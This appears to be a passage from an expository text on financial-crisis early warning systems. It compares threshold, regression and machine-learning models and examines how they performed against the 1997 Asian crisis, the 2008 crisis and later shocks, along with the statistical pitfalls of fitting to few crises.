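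Because crises are rare, some trees in a random forest may be trained on very few of them. A balanced random forest deals with this by leaving many quiet observations out of each tree's sample, but this makes the raw scores hard to read as probabilities. If crises make up 3 percent of the data but half of each tree's sample, a score of 50 percent indicates a risk of roughly 3 percent. An official who applied the one-third cut-off to the raw scores would act far too often.

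### The IMF's 2021 contest

The IMF calls the signals approach signal extraction, and used it for more than a decade as a core part of its regular assessment of country risks. To develop a new generation of models, Wiseman and colleagues compared it with logits, several kinds of tree model and support vector machines, which transform the data and then look for a boundary between crises and other observations. Some of the logits were penalized, which limited the size of their weights to reduce overfitting. The researchers also tried neural networks in limited experiments, without success.

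The signals method in this comparison differed slightly from the 1998 version. It set each threshold to minimize the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, which is equivalent to minimizing the loss function with θ = 0.5.

The models used annual data and, in most of the tests, had to anticipate crises one to two years ahead.

| Type of crisis | Countries | Period | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
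| Sudden stops with large growth losses | 53 emerging economies | 1990–2017 | Signal extraction |
| Exchange market pressure | Advanced economies | 1990–2017 | Signal extraction |
| Exchange market pressure | Emerging economies | 1990–2017 | RUSBoost |
| Exchange market pressure | Low-income countries | 1990–2017 | Random forest |
| Fiscal crises | 188 of all income levels | 1980–2017 | Random forest |
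| Banking crises | 117 of all income levels | 1980–2017 | Balanced random forest |
| Slumps in growth | All income levels | 1980–2016 | Random forest |

RUSBoost builds decision trees in sequence, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees misclassified and leaving out many non-crisis observations. The fiscal crises include defaults, very large official loans, high inflation and loss of access to bond markets.

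The main test was a backtest, which imitates forecasting in real time. For banking crises, the team estimated each model on data through 2000 and tested it on the next three years, then added a year of data and repeated the process. But most banking crises after 2000 belonged to the 2008 wave, so a model could do well by predicting one event. The team therefore added cross-validation, holding out a block of consecutive years, estimating the model on all other years and testing it on the block. This covers more crises, but it can use later crises to predict earlier ones, which no forecaster could have done.

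Signal extraction's two wins come from backtests that began in 2007, so they also depend heavily on the crises around 2008. For exchange market pressure, the models were ranked by the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Signal extraction sets its thresholds to minimize that same sum, which may have given it an advantage. Its win on sudden stops is more convincing because signal extraction also had the largest area under the ROC curve.

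Hellwig's paper, which covers 418 crises in 188 countries, supports the fiscal result, though Hellwig also worked on the IMF's fiscal model. Out of sample, the usual econometric models did no better on average than an uninformed rule of thumb. Random forests, boosted trees and a penalized logit all did better, and their lead grew when Hellwig replaced a short list of variables with 748 data series. Since the penalized logit doesn't use trees, part of the gain probably comes from limiting how closely a model fits past crises.

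### Why a logit can win for banking crises

In *An Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Systemic Banking Crises* (2018), a discussion paper for Germany's central bank, Beutel, List and von Schweinitz instead found that a logit model predicted banking crises best, according to Wiseman and colleagues.

In the IMF's results, the ranking of the models depended heavily on the test. The ordinary logit did roughly as well as the balanced random forest in cross-validation but poorly in the backtest. The support vector machine did very well in the backtest but was nearly useless in cross-validation. The forest ranked first in cross-validation and second in the backtest, and the team chose it partly for this consistency. A different test period could easily have changed which model ranked first.

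The choice of countries could also matter. The IMF wanted one model for rich and poor countries alike. A forest can in effect learn different rules for different groups of countries, while a basic logit gives each variable the same weight everywhere. In a study of similar countries, this flexibility would help less and the forest would have fewer crises to learn from, so there is less reason to expect it to beat a logit.

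### Missing data, interactions and explanations

The signals approach handles missing data better than an ordinary probit because it can leave out an indicator that a country doesn't report. The probit drops any observation with a missing variable. With complete data, Berg and Pattillo's 23 countries would have given 6,992 monthly observations between January 1970 and April 1995, but their probit used only 5,025.

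The IMF team and Hellwig filled gaps in the data with the median value of the variable. This adds noise, but it allows a forecast for every country, and Hellwig found that keeping the extra observations could improve accuracy. However, a country that doesn't report its banks' foreign debts will look average on that measure, even if those debts are the reason it doesn't report them.

Forests have the clearest advantage when variables interact. In the IMF's banking model, risk rises once external debt passes about 15 percent of GDP, and rises more when US interest rates are high. For exchange market pressure, growth in foreign liabilities relative to domestic credit matters more during a credit boom.

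A probit allows for some interaction between variables because F is curved. In the invented example, raising reserve losses from the 50th to the 89th percentile adds 14 percentage points to the probability if overvaluation is at the 89th percentile, but only 9 points if it is at the 50th. Any stronger interaction needs its own term in the equation, and researchers must choose which terms to include. The IMF's 79 variables for external crises form 3,081 possible pairs, while the sample has only 61 sudden stops with large growth losses. The success of signal extraction on those sudden stops suggests that 61 crises may be too few to estimate interactions reliably in more complex models.

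The simpler methods are also easier to explain to a finance minister. With the signals approach, an official can list the indicators that have crossed their thresholds. A probit gives the effect of each variable. In Berg and Pattillo's version of the Frankel and Rose model, one more percentage point of overvaluation adds 0.17 points to the probability of a crash when the other variables are at their averages.

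A forest has no such list of weights, so the IMF team used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They illustrate it with a shared taxi. The fare to Alice's house is $6, and the fare to Bob's, farther along the same road, is $42. If Alice is counted first, she adds $6 and Bob adds $36. If Bob is counted first, he adds $42 and she adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives $3 for Alice and $39 for Bob. The same averaging divides a forest's risk score for a country among its variables, including any risk that arises only when two of them are high together.

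RUSBoost was the best predictor of exchange market pressure in emerging economies, but it did not work with the IMF team's procedure for calculating Shapley values, which they needed to explain the model's predictions. They used the second-best model, a random forest, instead.

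## The test of the 1997 Asian crisis

By the end of 1996, economists had proposed several models that explained past currency crises fairly well, but most of the evidence for them came from the crises used to build them. The Asian crisis made a tougher test possible. In a 1999 paper, Berg and Pattillo asked how well an analyst using these models in late 1996 would have predicted it.

Berg and Pattillo tested three models: the signals approach, Frankel and Rose's probit for currency crashes, and a model by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco of how Mexico's 1994 crisis spread to other countries. They re-estimated each one on earlier data and compared its forecasts with events in 1997. Because the original economists had specified the models before 1997, knowledge of which countries would collapse could not have influenced the weights or the choice of indicators. The test still involved some hindsight,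 since Berg and Pattillo used revised statistics that an analyst in 1996 would not have had and picked the models partly because they seemed applicable to Asia.

There were good reasons to expect the models to fail. Many economists blamed the crisis on weak bank supervision and poor corporate governance, which none of the models measured. Others saw it as a panic by foreign lenders, but none of the models included short-term foreign debt relative to reserves, the most direct measure of exposure to such a panic. On the other hand, Sachs thought Thailand's crisis closely resembled Mexico's, since both had an overvalued currency and a lending boom.

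### The signals approach

Berg and Pattillo set the thresholds and crisis probabilities for the signals approach using data from January 1970 to April 1995. Scoring a signal means checking whether a crisis followed within 24 months, so April 1995 was the latest month an analyst could score in April 1997, shortly before Thailand's devaluation. Strictly, an analyst working in December 1996 would have had to stop at December 1994.

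They then applied the thresholds to 23 countries over the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996. Of the 460 observations, 122 preceded a crisis. They used the same two cut-offs for the weighted index as on the earlier data. The rates and ratios below follow from their counts.

| | 25 percent cut-off | 50 percent cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Good alarms (A) | 31 | 5 |
| False alarms (B) | 52 | 1 |
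| Missed pre-crisis observations (C) | 91 | 117 |
| Correctly quiet observations (D) | 286 | 337 |
| Hit rate | 25% | 4% |
| False alarm rate | 15% | 0.3% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Alarms followed by a crisis | 37% | 83% |

The noise-to-signal ratio of 0.07 is lower than any indicator achieved in the 1998 results, but the cut-off that produced it caught only 5 of 122 pre-crisis observations. An official who used the ratio to choose between the two cut-offs would have picked the one that gave almost no warning of the Asian crisis. With equal weights on the miss rate and the false alarm rate, the 25 percent cut-off is more than twice as useful, and it remains better for any θ above about 0.41. The low ratio also rests on only six alarms, and it would have been 0.18 if one more of them had been false.

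The 25 percent cut-off did not do well either. A crisis followed 37 percent of its alarms and 24 percent of the observations without an alarm, compared with 27 percent of all observations. It classified 69 percent of observations correctly, while an analyst who never raised an alarm would have been right 73 percent of the time.

At this cut-off, the system performed worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. Its hit rate fell from 41 to 25 percent, while its false alarm rate stayed at about 15 percent. The share of alarms that were correct was 37 percent in both sets of data, but crises were more common in the new data. An alarm had doubled the probability of a crisis from the base rate of 18 percent in the original data, but raised it by only about two fifths in the new data.

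Berg and Pattillo report that the alarms were better than guesswork, a result significant at the 5 percent level. But their test treats the 460 observations as independent, even though the 122 pre-crisis observations could have come from as few as seven countries.

A further test added two indicators that economists already considered important before 1997: the current account balance relative to GDP and the level (not just the growth) of broad money relative to reserves. At the 25 percent cut-off, this raised the number of good alarms from 31 to 39 and the number of false alarms from 52 to 59. At the 50 percent cut-off, the expanded system gave no alarms.

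### Which countries looked vulnerable

A system that gets the timing wrong might still identify the countries most at risk. To test this, Berg and Pattillo ranked the 23 countries twice, by their average predicted probability of a crisis in 1996 and by the highest value of their crisis index in 1997. The rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 with the two added indicators, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. These correlations are respectable, but an official relying on the predictions could still have badly misjudged individual countries.

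| Country | Severity in 1997 | Predicted rank, original indicators | Predicted rank, two indicators added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| South Korea | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Philippines | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Brazil | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Much of the correlation comes from the low ranks the model correctly gave to countries such as Israel, Uruguay and Bolivia. The predicted probabilities for Thailand and Indonesia stayed below 17 percent throughout 1996, so neither would have set off an alarm at either cut-off that year. South Korea was above 30 percent only in the first half of the year. Brazil and the Philippines were consistently above 30 percent.

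If Brazil and the Philippines triggered alarms in all 12 months, they account for 24 of the 52 false alarms at the 25 percent cut-off. Calling these alarms false is a little harsh. The Philippine peso came under pressure in 1997, though not enough to count as a crisis under this definition. Brazil gave up its currency peg in January 1999, one month after the window for a December 1996 alarm closed.

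### The other two models

Annual data showed no crashes in Asia in 1997 under Frankel and Rose's definition, so Berg and Pattillo could judge Frankel and Rose's model only by how it ranked countries. For the 13 countries with enough data, the correlation between predicted and actual depreciation was 0.33. A correlation that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

They then tried to improve the model by measuring reserves against broad money instead of imports and adding a measure of openness to trade. On the data used to fit it, the new version flagged 38 of 60 crashes at a 25 percent cut-off, up from 26. But the correlation between its predictions and the 1997 outcomes fell to 0.12.

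Sachs, Tornell and Velasco instead wanted to explain why Mexico's crisis hurt some countries much more than others in early 1995. In their account, an overvalued currency and a boom in bank lending made an attack worse, but only in countries that had both low reserves and weak fundamentals. They estimated seven coefficients from 20 countries and explained 69 percent of the variation in the severity of the attacks.

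This result was fragile. When Berg and Pattillo used revised data for the same countries, the effect of overvaluation in vulnerable countries was no longer distinguishable from zero. When they added three more countries, the estimated effect of overvaluation more than doubled, that of lending booms halved, and the share of variation explained fell to 44 percent. The model's forecasts for 1997 had a correlation of 0.11 with the actual ranking. The best of several variants reached 0.23, which was still not statistically significant. Even when they re-estimated the model with 1997 data, it explained that year's crises somewhat less well than the signals approach had predicted them.

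Tornell (1999), in *Common Fundamentals in the Tequila and Asian Crises*, reached a much more favorable conclusion with a similar model. He found that the strength of the banking system, the real appreciation of the currency and the country's access to liquid funds largely explained which countries suffered most, and that the same relationship held in 1995 and 1997. His model, estimated only on the 1995 crisis, predicted the 1997 crisis about as well as the signals approach did.

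Berg and Pattillo accepted that Tornell's model fitted both crises, but they did not accept that it had passed an out-of-sample test, because he had settled on its form after seeing what happened in 1997. Small changes in how he defined the variables seemed to explain why his model succeeded where the original had failed. The 1998 crises were new to Tornell's model too, and Berg and Pattillo cite work by Bussière and Mulder showing that it predicted them poorly. The problem of fitting a complex model to very few crises therefore affects the choice of variables as well as their weights.

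Berg and Pattillo answered the question in their title "yes, but not very well." The "yes" depends entirely on the signals approach, the only one of the three approaches that its creators had designed for forecasting. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether thresholds in general are better than regressions. Berg and Pattillo's own probit model generally forecast better than the signals approach.

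### A more favorable reading

Edison also set her thresholds on data to April 1995, and she concluded that her enlarged system did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998. In Thailand, the number of indicators beyond their thresholds rose to six in May and June 1997, just before the devaluation. South Korea, Malaysia and the Philippines also showed growing signs of vulnerability before that summer, but Indonesia did not.

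Edison's ranking for December 1996 put Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Colombia at the top, followed closely by Malaysia, the Philippines, Turkey and India. She notes that all of these except India later had either a full crisis or persistent economic and financial trouble. But only Malaysia was among the four countries Berg and Pattillo found were hit hardest in 1997. In Edison's results, as in theirs, Indonesia looked fairly safe in late 1996, and by then so did South Korea.

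The two studies differ mostly over what should count as success. Edison wanted to find countries that deserved closer scrutiny, so she gave the indicators credit for identifying a country whose troubles fell short of a crisis or came after 1997. She also followed the indicators up to the eve of the crisis, while Berg and Pattillo stopped at December 1996. A cluster of signals in May 1997 could have helped an investor pull money out of Thailand, but it left the Thai government little time to change its policies.

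Edison also compared each Asian country with its own past. Crisis probabilities were higher on average in the two years before the crisis than over the decade as a whole, even in Indonesia. This test is much easier to pass than whether the system would have issued an alarm, because a probability can double and still be low. One of the indicators she added, short-term debt relative to reserves, also received most of its attention after the Asian crisis made its importance clear. Edison called the overall results mixed and warned against relying on the index alone.

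In response to the poor forecasts, Osband and Van Rijckeghem (2000), in *Safety from Currency Crashes*, suggested using thresholds to identify safe countries instead. For instance, if no country in the sample had ever crashed within a year of holding reserves worth more than three times its short-term debt, they would treat any country above that ratio as safe or nearly so.

With several such thresholds, they classified as safe 47 percent of the tranquil observations in 31 emerging markets between 1985 and 1998, and they put the risk of a crash in the cases classified as safe at under 1 percent. In effect, they required a hit rate of 100 percent and accepted a false alarm rate of 53 percent. About a quarter of the observations they could not classify as safe came before a crash. Their thresholds also passed a check against Brazil's devaluation in January 1999, which fell outside the sample.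 The obvious weakness is that a single crisis in a country that looked healthy would force them to move a threshold, perhaps a long way.

### Forecasts made in real time

After the Asian crisis, IMF staff adopted a probit model with five variables, including short-term debt relative to reserves. In *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises*, Berg and Pattillo report that this model would have given fairly high warnings for South Korea, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. The debt variable was the main reason for the warnings in South Korea and Indonesia. Economists had largely learned the importance of that variable from the Asian crisis itself, so the model explained the crisis in hindsight, and its first real test was its predictions for the period that followed.

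Berg and colleagues reported in 2005 on forecasts that IMF staff had tracked since 1999. Two short-horizon models from private banks generally forecast poorly, but one long-horizon model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores.

Those benchmarks were not hard to beat. The first rating agency action that Berg and Pattillo found in the Asian crisis countries was Moody's negative outlook for Thailand in February 1997. According to a table from the Institute for International Economics, Moody's gave Indonesia's foreign currency debt the same rating in December 1997, well into the crisis, as in January 1996. At an IMF forum in November 2001, Eduardo Borensztein, who led the IMF's work on these models, said that the models also did much better than interest rate spreads. He added that spreads probably reflect other risks besides a currency crisis, so they may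 be a poor benchmark even if markets are rational.

In absolute terms, the IMF's models were still weak. GAO's *International Financial Crises* (2003) describes internal IMF assessments of the signals approach and the five-variable probit, with alarms set at probabilities of 15 and 23 percent respectively. A crisis followed about 20 percent of alarms and about 9 percent of cases without an alarm, so the risk was roughly twice as high after an alarm. The models anticipated Turkey's crisis reasonably well but missed Argentina's in 2002.

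Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank described his bank's model at the same forum. The model estimated the chance that each of 19 emerging-market currencies would fall by at least 10 percent in the following month. In its first 20 months of live forecasts, from January 2000, it predicted 48 such falls, but only six occurred in total. At least 42 of the alarms were therefore false, and the error rates Garber quoted suggest that 46 were false and that the model missed four of the six falls.

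Garber nevertheless considered this a reasonably good performance. The bank had set its alarm threshold at a probability of only about 2 percent to maximize the profit from a simple trading strategy, and the strategy earned about as much on the live forecasts as on the original data. A trader who bets against a currency can make money if it falls by 6 percent, even though a forecaster would count the alarm as false.

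Kristin Forbes, then at the US Treasury, compared that model with those of Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse First Boston for 16 countries from January to October 2001. All three models placed the same country among the four most vulnerable in the same month only four times (Poland twice, Turkey once and Argentina once). Random rankings would have produced two or three such cases. The models never all placed the same country among the four least vulnerable in the same month. Carmen Reinhart, who chaired the forum, was not surprised, because early warning models are built to predict different events. But Forbes had chosen three that used many of the same variables to predict very similar events.

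## The test of the 2008 crisis and the record since

Economists had designed most of the early warning systems described so far for currency crises in emerging markets, but the 2008 crisis hit nearly every rich country. It raised the questions of whether the indicators had signaled that a crisis was coming and whether they had shown which countries would suffer most. Economists began work on the second question first because the damage was visible within months.

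### Which countries suffered most

In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) compared 107 countries. They tested more than 60 possible causes, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices, foreign reserves, government debt and corruption, all measured in 2006 or earlier.

First they needed a measure of severity, and no single statistic would do. Latvia's economy shrank by 4.6 percent in 2008 while its currency, which it held fixed against the euro, barely moved. Poland's economy grew by 4.8 percent while foreign currency became 19 percent more expensive there. Rose and Spiegel therefore treated severity as a hidden variable that shows up imperfectly in four visible ones: economic growth, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. Their model has two parts:

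measure j in country i = βⱼ × severityᵢ + error

severityᵢ = γ × causeᵢ + error

The first equation gives each of the four measures its own weight and error. The second relates severity to conditions before the crisis. Rose and Spiegel estimated both equations together, always including population and income per head and adding the other causes one at a time.

Measuring the damage went reasonably well. A simpler calculation from the same four measures ranked Iceland as the worst hit, followed by Ukraine and Estonia. But it also rated Japan as barely affected, partly because the yen appreciated, and Rose and Spiegel took that result as a reason for caution.

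Of more than 60 candidate variables, only the rise in the stock market relative to GDP between 2003 and 2006 robustly predicted how severely the crisis hit a country. The rise in house prices and the quality of bank regulation did not. Countries with current account deficits seemed to suffer more, but that effect disappeared once the model controlled for region and income group. With so many candidates, about three should pass a 5 percent significance test by chance, so a few scattered successes mean little. The stock market result is too strong to dismiss as chance, because the estimate was about five times its standard error.

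Rose and Spiegel thought their test was easy because they knew that a crisis had happened and which countries it had hit, and they fitted the model to the same crisis it was supposed to explain. A real warning system would also have to predict the timing of a crisis, using data that had not been used to fit it.

Rose and Spiegel offered three explanations for the failure and considered all of them ominous for warning systems. The causes might have differed from country to country, in which case no common model could find them. They considered this explanation strained, because the crisis struck so many countries at once. A truly global shock might instead have hit countries regardless of their regulation, finances or economic policies. Or the shock might have started in one country, plausibly the United States, and spread through links that the model left out. In the last two cases, the usual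 indicators would not show how well a country could withstand a shock from abroad.

Rose and Spiegel are a little too pessimistic. They say that a reliable warning system must be able to explain differences between countries. But an indicator such as Alessi and Detken's global credit gap can show that the whole world is at risk without ranking individual countries. Such an indicator would fail Rose and Spiegel's test completely but could still be useful to a central bank.

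### Reserves and overvaluation

Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They reviewed 83 earlier papers, nearly all about crises before 2008, and counted how many found each indicator statistically significant. Foreign reserves were significant in 50 papers and the real exchange rate in 48, the two highest counts. They then checked whether the same indicators, measured in 2007, predicted which countries the crisis would hurt.

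Countries' reserves predicted how much damage they suffered in the 2008 crisis. Frankel and Saravelos measured reserves in five ways, for example relative to GDP or to short-term debt, and compared each with five kinds of damage. Of the 25 regressions, 13 were significant at the 5 percent level, when about one would be expected by chance. The regressions overlap heavily, so the 13 results are not independent, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Overvaluation of the real exchange rate predicted falls in the currency but did not reliably predict the other kinds of damage.

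The two teams made different choices at almost every step:

| | Rose and Spiegel | Frankel and Saravelos |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 107, none with income per head below $4,000 | 58 to 156, depending on the outcome |
| Date of the indicators | 2006 or earlier | 2007 or earlier |
| Damage | Four measures merged into one | Falls in GDP, industrial production, share prices and the currency, and use of IMF loans, each tested separately |
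| Period | Mostly calendar 2008 | September 2008 to March 2009 for markets, mid-2008 to mid-2009 for output |

Frankel and Saravelos think the disagreement is probably due mainly to the period over which the crisis is measured. The crisis became severe only in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and output kept falling into 2009. Suppose one currency gains 20 percent by August 2008 and then loses 30 percent, while another holds steady and then loses 16 percent. Both end the year down 16 percent, so they look the same in annual data. But the first fell almost twice as far once the crisis arrived, and an overvaluation indicator would have singled it out.

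The results also depend on which outcome is measured. If overvaluation predicts only currency falls, combining currency movements with growth, share prices and credit ratings in one measure will dilute the effect. Rose and Spiegel cite a study by Fratzscher in which countries with below-average reserves saw their currencies fall by 23 percent against the dollar in 2008, compared with 7 percent for the others. But economists at the IMF, who measured damage by how far forecasters cut their growth predictions, found little role for reserves. They found instead that rapid credit growth and heavily indebted financial systems predicted larger cuts.

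Rose and Spiegel returned to the question several times. They found no consistent predictors, either in a paper that accounted for each country's links to the United States or in a 2011 paper that added data for 2009. Frankel and Saravelos attribute this to Rose and Spiegel's continued use of annual data. Frankel and Saravelos's own results do not depend on exact dates, since reserves and overvaluation were still good predictors when they measured currency changes from the end of June 2008 to the end of June 2009.

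Frankel and Saravelos have the better case on reserves, but the effect was modest. In a regression for 65 countries, reserves, past appreciation, income and a fixed exchange rate together explained 31 percent of the variation in currency pressure. A country would have needed extra reserves about equal to its GDP to reduce that pressure by one standard deviation, and few countries hold that much in total.

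The indicators did no better when Frankel and Saravelos turned them into alarms. They used reserves and income to estimate the probability that a country would need an IMF loan. A cut-off of one third caught about 30% of the countries that needed one and gave false alarms for about 20% of those that did not. The noise-to-signal ratio is about 0.67, so an alarm raised the odds of needing a loan by only about half. These figures also come from the same data used to estimate the model.

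Slow growth, a familiar warning indicator, had tended to precede earlier crises. In 2008 and 2009, however, output fell more in countries that had been growing fast, perhaps because credit booms had driven their growth. A threshold for weak growth fitted to crises before 2008 would have tended to flag the countries whose output fell least.

### Whether a crisis was coming

In November 2008 the G20 group of large economies asked the IMF, whose warnings before the crisis had been muted, to run new early warning exercises. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that indicators could have shown a crisis coming. It studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and looked for years in which credit and asset prices had both risen quickly.

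They call such a year a "red zone." Credit growth over the previous three years must be in the top fifth of all observations, and price growth must be in the top third. For businesses, debt must have risen by at least 9 percent of GDP and share prices by at least roughly 30 percent after inflation. For households, debt must have risen by at least 7.6 percent of GDP and house prices by at least roughly 14 percent. Unlike the 1998 thresholds, these are the same for every country.

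Rapid growth in credit and asset prices together is far more informative than credit growth alone, an interaction that separate thresholds miss. An increase of one standard deviation in the growth of private debt raised the probability of a crisis within three years by only about 5 percentage points. But a crisis followed within three years in 45 percent of business red-zone years and 37 percent of household ones, when both credit and prices were growing unusually fast, compared with about 7 percent of years when neither was.

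The warnings also tended to come early enough to be useful. No country in the business red zone had a GDP decline of 2 percent or more in the following year, but 40 percent had one within four years.

In the table, the hit rate is the share of crises with at least one signal in the three years before. The false alarm rate is the share of non-crisis years with at least one signal in the three years before.

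| | Business | Household | Either | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years with a signal | 75 | 114 | 170 | 19 |
| Signals followed by a crisis | 45% | 37% | 36% | 79% |
| Crises caught | 20 of 50 | 21 of 44 | 32 of 50 | 7 of 44 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 48% | 64% | 16% |
| False alarm rate | 11% | 16% | 21% | 3% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Minimizing the noise-to-signal ratio would again select the strictest rule, which misses 37 of 44 crises. Greenwood and colleagues also tried a looser "yellow zone," partly because many of the missed crises had fallen just short of the red-zone thresholds. A yellow-zone signal from either sector preceded 41 of the 50 crises, but four in five of these signals were false.

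The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. With a three-year window, the signals of 2004 to 2006 count as good and those of 2002 and 2003 as false. An official who acted on the first signal would have appeared wrong for five years. Sweden also had false signals when it entered the business red zone in 1987, one year too early to count for its 1991 crisis, and again in 1998, ten years before its next crisis.

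Germany is the clearest miss. It was nowhere near the red zone in 2007 and had a crisis in 2008. But in 2007 about a third of the countries in the sample were in the business red zone, and slightly more than a third were in the household one. When Greenwood and colleagues added these shares to their model, Germany's estimated probability of a crisis within three years came to 37 percent. This suggests an answer to Rose and Spiegel's puzzle. If a boom abroad can bring down banks in a country without a boom of its own, that country's own indicators will not show how badly it will suffer.

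Greenwood and colleagues designed their study after 2008, so it doesn't show that anyone would have warned of a crisis in 2006. When they set each year's thresholds using only data up to that year, being in the business red zone raised the probability of a crisis by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 in the main analysis. For the household red zone, the increase fell from 30 points to 24. When they ended the data in 2000, the business result barely changed and the household result became stronger. The results weakened somewhat when they also recalculated the thresholds from the data before 2000.

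These checks address hindsight in the thresholds but not in the choice of what to measure. Greenwood and colleagues defend that choice by replying that the theory of credit booms behind their indicator is decades old. Borio and Lowe had also reported in 2002 that rapid growth in credit and asset prices preceded banking crises in 34 countries. The main idea was therefore known before the crisis, and an analyst who took it seriously would have had grounds for alarm about the United States. The combination of a top fifth and a top third was not yet known, though the results do not depend much on those exact values.

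### Predictions without revised data

Even a test that uses only data from years before each prediction can overstate a warning system's accuracy, because statistical offices revise their figures for years and researchers usually use the latest version. Officials at the time would have had rougher figures, or only forecasts.

Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, measured the difference for 15 emerging economies. They fitted a logit model and a set of single-indicator thresholds to data from 1991 to 2010, then tested both on 2011 to 2017, a period with nine currency crises. They ran the test once with the revised figures available in October 2018 and once with forecasts economists had published a year ahead. The table shows the logit model's results when a probability of 25 percent triggers an alarm. A hit is an alarm in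 one of the four quarters before a crisis.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2010, the data used to fit the model | 95% | 8% |
| 2011–2017, revised data | 77% | 10% |
| 2011–2017, forecasts | 66% | 9% |

The hit rate fell by 18 percentage points on new crises and by another 11 when forecasts replaced revised data. The size of the second drop depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 15 percent, revised data and forecasts did almost equally well, with hit rates of 86 and 83 percent and false alarm rates of 20 and 17 percent, respectively.

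The test is too harsh in that it uses forecasts made a year ahead, which are usually less accurate than the first official figures. An official could have used those figures after a short wait once the period had ended. The test is also too lenient in that Boonman and colleagues had no forecasts for domestic credit or currency overvaluation, two of the more important variables in the model, so they used revised data for both even in the forecast version.

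They also describe two earlier studies that used figures as first published. Gunther and Moore found that a warning system for banking crises did worse with first releases than with revised data for 1996 to 1998. Reagle and Salvatore estimated a model of the Asian crisis for 54 emerging economies using World Bank data as published in 1996, and the estimates changed significantly when they used the 1999 and 2004 revisions. An analyst in 1996 might therefore have done even worse than Berg and Pattillo did with revised data.

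The logit did better than the single thresholds on the new crises at every cut-off below 30 percent. Four of the nine single indicators gave a signal before every crisis, but one of them, the change in inflation, also gave a signal in 96 percent of tranquil quarters. The most useful indicator was probably the change in the ratio of imports to reserves. With revised data, it gave a signal in 87 percent of pre-crisis quarters and a false alarm in 30 percent of the others. With forecasts, the figures were 69 percent and 26 percent.

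The logit missed the 2015 crises in Brazil and Malaysia with either kind of data. Boonman and colleagues point to political scandals, doubts about reform, high debt and dependence on commodities in both countries. Their indicators included debt but not scandals, which a quarterly data series probably could not have captured.

### Shocks since 2020

Data on credit, reserves or exchange rates could not have predicted the recession of 2020, because a virus caused it. Indicators could at most have shown which countries would cope badly with a sudden loss of income. Even that is hard to test, because governments and central banks gave borrowers and banks enormous support. A country with heavy private debts may have avoided a banking crisis in 2020 because its banks were sound or because the support saved them.

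The bank failures of March 2023 were more predictable, but not from national totals. Silicon Valley Bank, in California, had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The danger depended on each bank's exposure to rising rates, which supervisors could find in the bank's own accounts. A threshold on national credit growth was unsuited to detecting it because figures for the whole US economy average out the differences between banks.

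Debt distress in emerging markets usually builds more slowly, which gives indicators a better chance of detecting it. Zambia defaulted on foreign bonds in 2020, and Sri Lanka and Ghana suspended payments on much of their foreign debt in 2022. Sri Lanka had almost run out of usable foreign reserves by then, so reserves, the top indicator in Frankel and Saravelos's review, would have correctly indicated higher risk. The pandemic had cut off the country's income from tourism, and the jump in fuel and food prices after Russia invaded Ukraine made matters worse. An indicator could show how little room the country had to absorb such shocks, but could not predict them. Three defaults picked out afterwards can't establish a false alarm rate, because that would require counting the countries that had equally low reserves and kept paying.

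## Fitting thresholds to a small number of crises

Warning systems usually do worse on new crises than on the ones used to fit them. One reason is that even a data set with thousands of observations may contain few crises. Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2012), in *Macroeconomic Imbalances as Indicators for Debt Crisis in Europe*, fitted thresholds for government debt crises in 11 euro countries, using monthly data from January 1999 to November 2011. The data cover about 1,700 country-months, but only five of the countries had a crisis, and all five crises came at the end of the period, after the same global shock.

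The 24 months before a crisis are nearly one observation. A government that owes 110 percent of GDP in one month will owe about the same in the next, and the same crisis follows both months. For estimating an average, n observations that all have a correlation of r with one another contain as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. If r is 0.9, the 24 months are worth 1.1 independent observations. Crises in the same wave also resemble one another. If the correlation between the five euro crises is 0.5, they are worth 1.7 separate crises, and their 120 pre-crisis months are worth about 1.8 independent observations. These correlations are invented, but the true ones are probably high too.

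With so little information, an indicator can appear to predict crises by chance. Suppose an indicator is unrelated to crises but is high 30 percent of the time, in spells lasting several years. It has a 30 percent chance of being high before any one crisis. If ten unrelated crises occur, the chance that it is high before at least eight of them is only about 0.2 percent. But if all ten occur in one wave and the indicator rises and falls together in every country, that chance rises to 30 percent.

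### How searching produces success

Researchers also test many indicators and keep the best ones. If an indicator is pure noise, it has a 5 percent chance of passing a 5 percent significance test. With 15 such indicators, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54

With 89 indicators, the number in Alessi and Detken's study of asset price booms, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one would pass, and four or five would pass on average.

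Trying several thresholds for each indicator makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If the search doubles each indicator's chance of a lucky pass from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of 15 passes rises from 54 to 79 percent. Real indicators are correlated, which usually lowers these figures somewhat. But researchers also choose the crisis definition, the window and the countries, and each alternative they try gives the indicators another chance to pass by luck.

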